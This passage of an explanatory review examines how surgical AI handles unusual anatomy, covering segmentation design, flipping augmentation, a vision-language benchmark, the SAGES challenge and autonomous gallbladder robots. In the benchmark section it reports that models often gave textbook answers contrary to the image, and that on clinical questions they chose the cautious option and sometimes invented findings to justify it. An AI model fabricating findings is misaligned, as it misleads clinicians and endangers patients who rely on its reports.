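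Context could also make the model less accurate on rare anatomies. If the model has learned that a duct never appears in a certain place at a certain phase, the context will make it less likely to label one there, even when the duct is plainly visible. This is an inference from the model's design. de Jong and colleagues report no separate test on unusual anatomy, and their source videos come with little information about the patients, so it would be hard to find out which patients had unusual anatomy.

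The harm from relying on context probably depends on the kind of anatomy. In a patient with complete reversal, the surgeon exposes the same organs in roughly the same order, so the operation and phase may still be good guides. An extra duct or an artery crossing the hepatocystic triangle is more worrying, because the context gives no reason to expect it. Context might help with an inflamed gallbladder whose borders are blurred, since the structures underneath are the usual ones.

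### A label for everything

A typical segmentation model computes a score for each class on its list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(class) = e^score(class) / sum of e^score over all classes

Suppose the list has three classes, and a stretch of tissue scores 4 for cystic duct, 2 for artery and 1 for background. The model then outputs an 84 percent probability of cystic duct. If the tissue is instead an unexpected duct that fits nothing on the list very well, the scores might be −4, −6 and −7. The probability of cystic duct is still 84 percent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. It measures how much better one label fits than the others, but does not measure whether any of them fits well. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs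 therefore has to use another signal, or be tested carefully if it relies on this one.

The list of classes used in training also matters. The ATLAS annotations distinguish 41 classes, but the team trained the model on 27. They merged the cystic duct, the common bile duct and the hepatic duct into one class, "bile duct", partly because such structures are hard to tell apart through the camera. Most of the injuries in Way and colleagues' series came from confusing these ducts. Even a perfect outline from this model would not show a surgeon which duct was about to be cut, and its bile duct outlines are poor, with a Dice score of 0.33. The team also relabelled some rare classes as background, which trains a model to ignore those structures even when they are visible.

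A model's output can be stable from frame to frame and still be wrong. ATLAS scored only 0.03 for the hepatic ligament, yet its predictions for that structure stayed the same for 69 percent of the pixels over runs of 12 frames. On a screen, such a steady outline might look more trustworthy than it is. Adding an "Unsure" option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, either. When Mayer and colleagues gave vision-language models that option, the models used it for 2.5 percent of atypical images and 3.1 percent of typical ones.

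Developers write some assumptions about anatomy into the software by hand. *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023) describes the cystic duct and the cystic artery as the only two structures connecting the gallbladder to the body. This is roughly the textbook anatomy, but Meredith and colleagues' patient had two branches of the artery.

Programs for CT and MRI scans, which surgeons use to plan operations, often contain stricter rules. In a competition to outline kidneys on CT, one team assumed that nobody has more than two, so it kept only the two largest pieces that its model had marked as kidney. *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation* (2019) reports that this entry came fourth, with a kidney Dice score of 0.974. The rule is sensible for most patients, but someone with a transplanted kidney usually has three.

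*VIBESegmentator* (2024), which labels whole-body MRI scans, kept only the largest piece of any organ that normally forms one compact mass. Applying such a rule to the spleen would make a patient with several small spleens, an anomaly that can accompany reversed organs, appear to have just one. *Towards Unifying Anatomy Segmentation* (2023) describes similar clean-up rules, including one that confines each label to its usual region of the body. That rule might erase part of a stomach that had slipped into the chest through a hernia.

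These rules raise average scores by removing stray fragments, which are much more common than extra organs. But they can't always distinguish a fragment from an extra organ.

### Mirror images

Many vision models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each patch matches. If an organ moves within the image, the same filters still respond to it at its new position. This gives the network considerable tolerance for shifts but none for reflection.

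A filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 responds to an edge that goes from dark to bright. On a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 it gives +1. On the mirrored row, 1, 0, 0, it gives −1. Many networks set negative responses to zero before the next layer, so they need another filter to detect the mirrored edge. They will have one, because edges face both ways in every picture. But they may well not have one for the mirrored curve of a duct into a gallbladder if the duct always curves the same way in the training images. Transformers, the type of network that ATLAS uses, have no built-in tolerance for mirror images either.

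Developers can easily supply the missing examples by flipping training images at random. nnU-Net, a widely used program for building models that outline structures in medical scans, does this by default. According to *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), it mirrors each training sample along each axis with a probability of one half. A three-dimensional scan has three axes, and an odd number of flips produces a mirror image, so half of the samples show mirror-image anatomy. A collection of 1,000 patients would include 0.1 people with reversed organs on average, but flipping supplies around 500 artificial examples in every pass through the data.

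Random flipping does little harm for labels such as "liver" or "gallbladder", because a mirrored liver is still a liver. None of the ATLAS labels includes a side, and de Jong and colleagues used random flipping. Their model may therefore handle reversed organs better than one trained only on ordinary views, though that is also untested.

Flipping scans causes problems when the labels name a side. If a developer flips a scan but keeps the label "left kidney", that kidney appears where a right kidney normally would. The network then gets two similar images with opposite labels, and it can't reliably tell left from right unless something else in the image indicates the side.

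Dental scans show how much left-right flipping during training can hurt. Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation*, trained nnU-Net on 480 jaw scans, where the label for each tooth depends on its side. Turning off left-right flipping raised the Dice score from 0.74 to 0.91 on the 63 scans most like the competition's test cases, and from 0.82 to 0.86 across all 480. Turning off the other flips as well made the results slightly worse, so the problem was specifically confusion between left and right, and the network had benefited from seeing jaws upside down and back to front.

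The team says mirroring usually does no harm, because the network can tell left from right by the placement of the organs, whereas a jaw offers few such clues. But *TotalSegmentator* (2022), which labels 104 structures on CT scans from many parts of the body, dropped mirroring because the model could not otherwise separate left structures from right ones. *VIBESegmentator* dropped it for the same reason. This confusion may arise because these networks train on cropped pieces of a scan, and a crop around one kidney may not include the liver.

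Without mirroring, TotalSegmentator labels left and right very accurately. *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations* (2024) found that, on chest scans from a lung cancer screening programme, it put 55 of 56 paired structures on the correct side more than 95 percent of the time. Nearly all screening participants have ordinary anatomy, so this result doesn't show how well it labels patients with reversed organs. *Anytime, Anywhere, Anyone* (2024) justifies removing mirroring by calling it "not anatomically valid for abdominal CT scans", but one person in every 5,000 to 10,000 does have mirrored anatomy.

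Even when flipping works, it may give a reversed patient the wrong side labels. The left kidney normally lies near the spleen, and it still does in a flipped image. A network trained on both versions can learn to call whichever kidney is near the spleen "left". In someone with complete reversal the spleen is on the right, so the network would label the right kidney "left", an alarming mistake before an operation to remove a kidney. This is an inference from how the labels work, not a published test result. Developers could avoid the problem by swapping the side names whenever they flip an image, but only for organs named after the side they are on. The chambers of the heart keep their names when the heart is reversed, so its "left" atrium lies on the right.

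### What a flip cannot imitate

Flipping an image mirrors the anatomy but leaves every connection unchanged. If two structures enter the gallbladder before the flip, two enter it afterwards. Flipping therefore imitates a complete, uncomplicated reversal well, but almost every other variant poorly. It can't produce a second cystic artery, a right hepatic duct that joins low enough to be mistaken for the cystic duct, a partial reversal, or the winding portal vein seen in Suvarna and colleagues' patient.

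Other ways of altering training images have similar limits. Stretching and bending a scan, as *VIBESegmentator* did, changes the shape of a duct but not where it joins. The cut-and-paste method of Seidlitz and colleagues comes closer to simulating displaced organs, because it puts them among unfamiliar neighbours, but each pasted organ still comes from an animal with ordinary anatomy. To learn what an aberrant duct looks like, a model needs real or convincingly simulated images of aberrant ducts, labelled as such.

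## How do AI systems perform when tested on unusual anatomy?

AI systems perform badly on the one benchmark built for unusual anatomy. It tested general-purpose and medical chat models on still images, such as X-rays and CT slices, rather than surgical vision models on operative video. The largest public test on surgical video covers 1,000 gallbladder removals but has no labels for unusual anatomy. Readers therefore have to infer how a surgical model would handle reversed or other variant anatomy from two tests that barely overlap.

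### Counting kidneys and fingers

Mayer and colleagues first posted their benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, in December 2025 and have since revised it. It contains 200 images from public collections, covering seven kinds of imaging and 20 regions of the body. Half show typical anatomy and half a rare variant, such as a fused kidney, an extra finger or a heart on the right side of the chest. Each image of a variant is paired with a typical image, and both come with the same question.

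The 34 questions are simple ones, such as how many fingers are visible or which side the tip of the heart is on. The right answer for a variant always differs from the textbook answer, so a model that gave the textbook answer regardless of the image would get every typical image right and every atypical one wrong.

The team tested 25 vision-language models, which averaged 71 percent accuracy on typical images and 28 percent on atypical ones. Three medical students with little experience of reading scans averaged 91.2 percent on the typical images and 83.0 percent on the atypical ones. The variants are a little harder for people too, but that can't account for the models' drop of 43 percentage points.

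| | Typical images correct | Atypical images correct | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
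| Lingshu-7B | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

The bias rate is the percentage of atypical images for which a model gives the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. When a hand had extra fingers, the models answered "five" in 74 percent of cases. They counted two kidneys in 96 percent of cases where the patient had a single fused one. When one of the ureters, the tubes that drain the kidneys, was duplicated, they still counted two ureters in 84 percent of cases.

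A model can have a low bias rate and still perform poorly. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, had the lowest bias rate because most of its mistakes were of some other kind, but it also had the lowest accuracy on variants. Nearly nine in ten of GPT-5's mistakes on atypical images were the textbook answer. Its accuracy averaged 44 percent but varied widely by question, and it got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions.

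Accuracy on typical images is a poor guide to accuracy on variants. The four models with the highest accuracy on typical images all scored below average on variants. A model that relies on textbook anatomy will score well whenever the textbook answer is correct. Medical training seems to have improved accuracy only on typical images. MedGemma 4B, which has the same architecture as Gemma 3 4B, scored 26 points higher on typical images but no higher on atypical ones.

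The team repeated the test five times with the three best models and found much the same gap each time, so chance variation in the answers does not explain it. Image quality does not seem to explain it either, because the gap remained when the team blurred all the images and added noise.

### Attempted remedies

Larger models were barely more accurate on atypical images. The largest of the five Qwen3-VL models has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it scored 25.9 percent on these images, compared with 25.0 percent for the smallest. On typical images, accuracy rose from 71 to 78 percent. More reasoning also made little difference. When Mayer's team ran three leading models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, accuracy on variants changed by only 1 to 4 points, and sometimes fell.

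When the prompt mentioned that the image might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy, seven of eight models improved on variants by 4 to 14 points, and the eighth got worse by 6. The team tried nine further prompts on the three best models. In one, they asked the model to describe the image before answering, and in another, they asked it to reason in German, in case the habit was tied to English text. They also showed each model two solved examples, one typical and one atypical. None of this closed the gap. The models rarely chose the "Unsure" option, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

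The team tested whether the models recognized the anatomy correctly and made mistakes only when putting it into words. They asked two of the models to draw a box around every kidney, finger or other structure to be counted, and then counted the boxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number for 83.7 percent of typical images and 9.9 percent of atypical ones. Qwen3-VL 235B did so for 57.5 percent of typical images and 18.0 percent of atypical ones.

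Only one change to the prompt had a large effect. The team told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave them an atypical answer, and asked them to reject it only if they saw direct visual evidence against it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44 to 95 percent on atypical images, where the suggested answer was correct, but fell from 80 to 42 percent on typical images, where it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed in a similar way, while Llama 4 Maverick's changed far less.

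This does not solve the problem, because whoever writes the prompt must already know the anatomy. But it suggests that a correct scan report could help such a model a good deal, and that a mistaken one could do about as much harm.

### Caution without recognition

A model that miscounts kidneys might still be able to flag an image as unusual so that a human can review it. To test this, Mayer and colleagues asked ten of the models whether each image showed anything atypical. Most of the models answered yes for the majority of images, including typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 99 of the 100 atypical images, but its explanation identified the relevant variant in only about a third of those, and no other model did better. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a "typical" image could contain an unrelated abnormality. Even so, a warning raised for nearly every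 patient would not help a surgeon.

The researchers then wrote two-option clinical questions for 70 of the images. In one example, a woman is about to give birth prematurely and the hospital has called one resuscitation team for the newborn. An ultrasound image shows how many babies to expect, and the model must decide whether one team is enough.

On these questions, all three models tested did much better on atypical images than on typical ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. GPT-5 was right on 88.6 percent of atypical images and 22.9 percent of typical ones. The models' written reasoning suggests that they did better because they tended to choose the more cautious option, not because they recognised the anatomy better. That option was correct only for the atypical images, and the models sometimes invented findings to justify it. Across both kinds of image, the models were right 49 to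 61 percent of the time, while always choosing the cautious option would have scored 50 percent.

A robot that stops for every patient would look very safe in a test that included only unusual patients. The test would have to include ordinary patients as well to show that the robot also stops when the anatomy is normal.

### How much of this carries over to surgery?

Only four of the benchmark's 100 atypical images go with the question most relevant to reversed organs, which is about the position of the heart. If a model got all four wrong, its true accuracy on such images could still be around 50 percent. By contrast, 30 of the atypical images concern fingers and toes or the ventilation of the lungs.

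The general-purpose models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, this benchmark's images are public, so a later model might score high because it trained on them.

The chat models tested are also a different type of system from the models that label organs in operative video. Mayer and colleagues caution that their box-drawing test doesn't assess conventional detection or segmentation systems built for one task. They add that the benchmark doesn't directly show that models do worse on clinically relevant tasks when patients have atypical anatomy. A segmentation model has no text prompt that could bias it, and it doesn't generate stock phrases such as "two kidneys". It can still depend on an organ's surroundings, as Seidlitz and colleagues found in pigs, but a test of chat models can't measure how large that problem is. The benchmark provides good evidence that anatomical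 priors can override a clear image, but little evidence about how often this would happen in an operating room.

A few researchers have tested vision-language models on gallbladder surgery, though not on anatomical variants. A method from You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) splits the judgement of the critical view of safety into smaller checks, which improved average precision by 12 to 14 percent over the best alternative. The three models they tested were reliable when checking what was visible or whether an instrument blocked the view, but much more variable when checking the anatomical evidence that decides whether it is safe to clip.

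### The SAGES challenge

The best public test of purpose-built surgical models is the competition whose videos Xiang and colleagues used. The organisers gathered 1,419 donated videos over three years and kept 1,000, according to *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025). To qualify as raters, candidates had to pass an exam by matching expert ratings at least 75 percent of the time. Of the 67 who reached the exam, 27 passed and 20 rated videos.

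Three raters per video marked every condition of the critical view on one frame every five seconds. Thirteen teams trained models on 700 videos and submitted them as sealed programs, which the organisers ran on the other 300. The models could not use later frames, as in a live operation.

The main score, mean average precision, measures how well a model ranks the frames that meet each condition above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of frames that meet the condition. The table compares the three best teams with an existing model that the organisers retrained.

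| Team | All conditions | Triangle cleared | Lower gallbladder freed | Two structures only | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm (Stanford) | 69.1 | 85.3 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Theator (company) | 68.9 | 83.6 | 63.9 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| SDS-HD (German Cancer Research Center) | 68.8 | 83.9 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 59.1 |
| Comparison model | 59.1 | 73.4 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 50.6 |

The models were good at judging whether the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle. They were worst at judging whether exactly two structures entered the gallbladder. An extra duct or artery would violate this condition, so the low score is discouraging, but it doesn't measure how well the models detect variants. Only 413 of the 1,000 videos met the condition. In most of the others, the surgeon had presumably not yet exposed the duct and artery well enough, so a model could learn to recognise incomplete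 dissection without learning to spot a third structure.

Alapatt and colleagues say the best systems are approaching expert level, partly because the top five beat a "lower bound" for experts. This bound is the score of an imaginary rater who agrees with the panel when it is unanimous and takes the minority side when it splits. Real experts would sometimes side with the majority, so this is a low standard.

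### Other countries, other cameras

A model can do well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and poorly elsewhere. The robustness score in the table partly addresses this. The organisers divided the test videos in ten ways, by country, camera maker, type of surgery (robotic or conventional keyhole), use of dye or X-ray, and the raters' confidence. They scored each model on every subset, discarded its worst result as a possible fluke, and reported the next worst.

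The three best teams scored about 10 to 11 points lower on this measure than on the full test set. The drop on single conditions was sometimes much larger. For example, Farm's score for freeing the lower gallbladder fell from 65.3 to 35.4. Teams that did well overall also tended to be more robust, but Alapatt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between robustness and any design or training choice.

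These drops are hard to interpret. The test set averages fewer than 17 videos per country, so a few difficult operations could lower a subset's score. Average precision also tends to fall when fewer frames meet the condition, even if the model distinguishes them from other frames equally well. Some of the drop may reflect how surgeons operate in a given subset rather than a failure of the model. The scores are also not broken down by hospital, so they can't show how much performance varies between sites.

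de Jong and colleagues tried a more direct form of transfer. They ran ATLAS on CholecSeg8k without training it on that collection, and report that it matched a model developed specifically for it. This is encouraging, though the collection is small.

These comparisons don't measure how models handle unusual anatomy. A new hospital has different cameras, instruments and surgical habits, but a patient there will probably still have ordinary ducts. A model might pass all of these tests and still fail on an aberrant duct, even at the hospital where it was trained.

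The challenge may also have excluded some of the most relevant patients. The task requires a clear view of the last 90 seconds before the surgeon places a clip, so the organisers left out operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, for instance by converting to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder. The remaining 1,000 patients are those in whom the surgeon felt able to go ahead. Surgeons often change strategy because they can't make out the anatomy, so the excluded patients may have included some with unusual anatomy.

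### What an average can hide

Reinke and colleagues argue that weak validation is common throughout surgical AI. With 92 experts, they catalogued pitfalls in the data, the choice of metric, and the way researchers average and report results. They used a Delphi process, in which a panel answers successive rounds of questions to reach agreement. They also reviewed published papers and found that the pitfalls were widespread.

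In the SAGES challenge, a model's score depends heavily on the metric. The conditions are not met in most frames, so a model that always answered "not met" would usually be right. Farm's model labelled 89.9 percent of frames correctly for the two-structures condition, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false positives, was only 53.6 percent. SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) gives the winner, Theator, about 96 percent "concordance with expert annotations" but doesn't define the measure. Alapatt and colleagues report that Theator's model got all three conditions right in 75.6 percent of frames. A surgeon who had read only the summary might overestimate the model's accuracy.

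Metrics made for single pictures can also miss problems that appear only in video. Reinke's team describes predictions that flicker between right and wrong from one frame to the next, yet score higher on accuracy than a steadier set. In another example, the average score for outlining instruments looks acceptable over a whole operation but is far lower in the two most important and complex phases. Their experiments show that ignoring the structure of the videos can change which algorithm ranks first.

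Average scores can also hide poor performance on patients with rare anatomy. Reporting results for these patients separately would reveal it, but someone first has to record which patients have unusual anatomy, whereas many datasets already label surgical phases.

Better test scores don't always lead to better care, either. Reinke and colleagues cite software that finds polyps during bowel examinations. Its developers had validated it by showing improved detection metrics, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not improve detection of adenomas, the clinically relevant growths. It also produced more irrelevant findings and made the procedures longer.

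### The missing test on surgical video

No published study appears to have tested a surgical vision model on video from patients with situs inversus totalis, or on videos labelled for aberrant bile ducts or arteries. The models' error rate on such patients is therefore unknown.

Difficult surgery has had more attention than unusual anatomy. Golany, Aides and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, developed a model to recognise the steps of complicated gallbladder removals. According to the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, they used 371 videos and counted an operation as complex if it involved major bleeding, a perforated gallbladder or a major bile leak. These events during surgery can happen in a patient with ordinary anatomy and may not happen in one with an aberrant duct.

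Newer guidance systems would need separate testing, because some depend on standard landmarks. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trained a model on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" where dissection is dangerous. The zone lies below an imaginary line that starts at Rouvière's sulcus, a groove in the liver. This definition follows a recognised surgical guideline and should suit most patients. In someone with a left-sided gallbladder, the usual line might mark the wrong tissue or be impossible to draw, though this is an inference from the definition, not a reported failure.

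Complete reversal might be the easier case. One SAGES entrant, Caresyntax, flipped images from left to right during training, so its model may handle a mirrored abdomen better than some higher-ranked models. The challenge couldn't test this because it had no group of patients with reversed organs to score.

Researchers could use the SAGES videos to start filling the gap for local variants. Surgeons would have to rewatch the clips and note every extra duct or artery they could see, and the organisers could then rescore the existing entries on those patients. This would miss variants that lie out of frame or under tissue. It would do almost nothing for situs inversus totalis, because the collection probably includes no such patient. Someone would have to collect video of those patients from the surgeons who publish such cases.

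## How much unusual anatomy have surgical robots met so far?

Autonomous surgical robots have met very little unusual anatomy. Developers have tested them on small numbers of animals or animal organs. The team that built the best-known gallbladder robot excluded organs with unusual ducts or arteries from the training data. A later study from the same laboratory included abnormal gallbladders, and its best systems succeeded in half of the trials.

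### STAR and its markers

In 2022 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Axel Krieger's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, stitched bowel together in a live pig. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, its endoscope combined 3D imaging with near-infrared fluorescence, which let the robot follow markers on the tissue. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) adds that STAR worked in a highly controlled setting and followed a rigid plan.

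The robot followed the markers to know where to stitch, so people had already identified the anatomy before it moved. STAR showed that a robot could sew soft, living tissue precisely, but it did not test whether a robot could recognise an organ or notice a vessel out of place.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

Krieger's laboratory then turned to imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a da Vinci robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct and cystic artery without human control. They tested it on organs removed from pigs.

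The robot starts once someone has exposed the duct and the artery. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the other tube. The team counts 17 tasks, including the instrument's return to a home position after every clip and cut.

SRT-H divides the work between two policies, which are learned rules for turning camera images into decisions or movements. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest endoscope frames and produces three outputs:

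- an instruction for the current task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a flag that indicates whether something needs correcting
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me"

The flag determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. The policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of arm movement. The robot pauses for a person to load a clip or change an instrument.

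*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy was 97 percent accurate for the next task, 95 percent for the flag and 70 percent for the corrective instruction. A wrong correction doesn't necessarily ruin the operation, because the policy issues a new one three seconds later. The data collectors deliberately put the instruments in bad positions and recorded how they got them out, to teach the policy to recover.

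Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show three such recoveries. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the robot backs off to clip only one. In the others, an instrument overshoots its target or misses the gallbladder. The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science.

These are all errors in the instrument's position. The corrections come from a list of 18 kinds of movement, which includes no correction for mistaking another tube for the cystic duct. The correction system therefore addresses what Way and colleagues would call errors of skill, but not misidentification, which caused nearly all the bile duct injuries in their series.

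### Organs with two separable tubes

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the training data in *ImitateCholec*. It contains about 18,300 demonstrations, roughly 20 hours of recording, from only 34 pig gallbladders, or about 540 demonstrations per organ. The data collectors could repeat each task many times because they used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, making a real cut only in the last repetition.

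The conditions were also very uniform. A third robotic arm held each gallbladder almost vertical, a rack supported it from below, and the camera stayed still. The instrument openings matched the port positions of a human operation.

Before recording, the team dissected each organ until the critical view of safety was visible. If the cystic artery crossed the duct or branched, they discarded the organ. This removed about 10 percent of the tissues, or roughly four organs for the 34 they kept. The same screening would have excluded Meredith and colleagues' patient with reversed organs, whose surgeon clipped two branches of the cystic artery.

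Leaving out such organs is reasonable in a first experiment, but it means that the robot learned only from cases in which exactly two tubes, side by side, lead to the gallbladder.

The task labels rest on the same assumption. The recordings use the labels "left tube" and "right tube", which Hansen and colleagues say are typically the cystic duct and the cystic artery. In a patient with reversed organs, the two would probably swap places. That alone might do little harm, since the robot clips and cuts both tubes in the same way. A faulty dissection that left the main bile duct in one of the two positions would be more dangerous. The robot has no label for the main bile duct, so it could well clip and cut it as the "left tube". This is an inference from the labels, not a reported result.

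Simulation built on the same recordings would not supply the missing anatomy. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model to predict what the camera would show after each robot movement, so that developers could test policies without a robot or an organ. They call their early results on gallbladder surgery promising. However, the model learned how tissue looks and moves from the same pig gallbladder dataset, so it has no examples of the anatomy that was screened out.

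### Eight successes in eight trials

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on, and it completed all 17 tasks on each one. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H took nearly 41 percent longer than an expert surgeon but moved its instruments less and more smoothly.

Eight trials are too few to establish a high success rate. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each organ, and the organs are independent, its chance of eight straight successes is p^8. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate compatible with the result at one-sided 95 percent confidence:

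p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

A robot that failed on nearly one in three organs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. To show a success rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence, the team would need 299 successes in a row.

That calculation applies only to organs like those in the test. Hansen and colleagues don't say whether the eight test organs were screened in the same way as the training organs. A hypothetical robot that always succeeds on ordinary organs and always fails on the 10 percent with crossing or branching arteries would always score eight out of eight on screened organs. On unscreened organs it would still do so 43 percent of the time (0.9^8), which is the chance that none of the eight has such arteries.

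The team did vary the robot's starting position and the look of the tissue, using red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. The dye was a useful check of robustness to appearance, but it did not test whether the robot could handle a duct that follows an unusual course.

### What the developers said

The public claims about SRT-H went further than the test. When Johns Hopkins announced the result in July 2025, Krieger compared the system to "teaching a robot to navigate any road, in any condition". The Robot Report wrote that it could adapt to individual anatomical features in real time and had operated on "a lifelike patient". The robot coped with normal differences between eight organs, which partly supports the claim about individual anatomy. But the "patient" was a removed gallbladder and liver on a rack, and nobody has reported that any of the eight organs had a duct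 or artery variant.

According to the same article, SRT-H learned from videos of university surgeons, but Hansen and colleagues say that two non-clinical research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations. An experienced surgeon might have brought some knowledge of variants to the recordings, although the screening would have left little chance to use it.

Krieger was more cautious four months later in an interview with Medical Design Briefs, which mistakenly calls the new robot STAR. He said the tissue came "from a butcher shop" and that live animals were the next step. He called reliability the biggest engineering challenge and said an autonomous system must work across thousands of cases and diverse patient anatomies. He also said gallbladder removal was ideal for testing adaptability because it ranges from simple cases to ones with severe scarring and anatomical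 variations. The published training data covers mainly the simple cases.

Moving from removed organs to living bodies "brings several challenges" and needs further study, according to the paper, as reported by ZME Science. Living tissue bleeds and moves with each breath. The cameras on the instruments are also too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery.

### A test with switched tubes

The Johns Hopkins laboratory has since tested robots on abnormal gallbladders. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary surgical video could help train a robot. They recorded 700 demonstrations of cutting on an artificial gallbladder and added 700 video clips from the SRT-H training data. For the added clips, they estimated the robot's movements from the images, without using the recorded robot movements.

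The team tested three policies on gallbladders removed from pigs. ACT is a standard imitation-learning model, π0 is a general-purpose robot model, and GR00T-H had prior training on a large collection of surgical robot data. In the "normal" organs, the cystic duct was on the left of the picture, as in the training clips. In the "abnormal" ones, either the duct and artery had switched sides or the dissection was incomplete. Each policy had 20 trials per condition, and a trial counted as a failure if the robot took more than 40 seconds or looked likely to damage tissue.

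| Policy | Training data | Normal organs | Abnormal organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Artificial gallbladder only | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| ACT | With surgical video | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GR00T-H | Artificial gallbladder only | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GR00T-H | With surgical video | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| π0 | Artificial gallbladder only | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| π0 | With surgical video | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

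Adding video raised average success by 42 percentage points on normal organs and 23 on abnormal ones. With video, the three policies together succeeded in 53 percent of normal trials and 40 percent of abnormal trials. Chance could account for a gap of that size with so few trials, so the study doesn't establish that abnormal anatomy made the robots worse. None of the policies was reliable on either kind of organ, and Chen and colleagues say that success rates remain far from saturation.

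Switching the duct and the artery is the closest any of these experiments comes to reversed anatomy. The result is mildly encouraging, because a policy that always went to the same side would have done very badly. But the paper combines switched tubes with incomplete dissection, so the success rate for switched tubes alone is unknown. The target tube also already carried three clips when the robot started, so the robot could have looked for the clips instead of identifying the tube. In a real operation, someone would have to identify the tube before placing the clips.

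These success rates are not directly comparable with SRT-H's eight out of eight. SRT-H learned from precise recordings of the robot's movements on real tissue, whereas the estimated scissor positions in Chen and colleagues' clips were off by 9.5 mm on average.

### Following the edge of the gallbladder

Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago have automated part of a later step, peeling the gallbladder off the liver (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy*). They placed pig livers on a tray with the gallbladder facing up. Their system relies more on explicit geometry than SRT-H does, so its assumptions about anatomy are easier to see.

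A segmentation model first outlines the liver, the gallbladder and the liver bed, which is the patch of liver that the gallbladder used to cover. The software then thins the gallbladder's outline to a central line and takes the points to the right of that line as the boundary to dissect. One arm grasps the gallbladder and pulls until the boundary is almost straight, and the other moves an electrically heated hook along it. The software recalculates the boundary as the hook advances, because heat deforms the tissue.

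Using the best of the three segmentation models, the robot took an average of about 31 seconds over five trials to complete one pass along the boundary. The boundary points deviated from a smooth curve by about half a millimetre. In this paper, "dissection" means applying energy at the right place, not separating the organs. The measures cover speed, distance and steadiness, but not how often the hook damaged the liver or punctured the gallbladder.

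The central line works well because a gallbladder is roughly oval. A folded, divided or badly scarred one might produce a line with branches or gaps. The rule about the right-hand side is also specific to this set-up, so for an organ in mirror-image position, an engineer would probably have to reverse the rule and swap the jobs of the two arms. That change is simple if someone knows about the reversal in advance. Oh and colleagues report no test on such an organ, and each segmentation model had only five trials.

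### Live animals

A learned policy has removed the appendix from live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. They trained the policy on these recordings, then ran it on four other rabbits with two robotic arms and an electric current for cutting.

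The robot finished the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position near the limit of its joints, and a safety controller stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later. By the same kind of calculation as before, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 25 percent.

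This was shared autonomy, in which the surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation to the policy, and could take over at any time. The policy was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds per animal. A model built to recognise the phase from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time under the endoscope used for these operations. So a different camera view was enough to make phase recognition unreliable, even without unusual anatomy.

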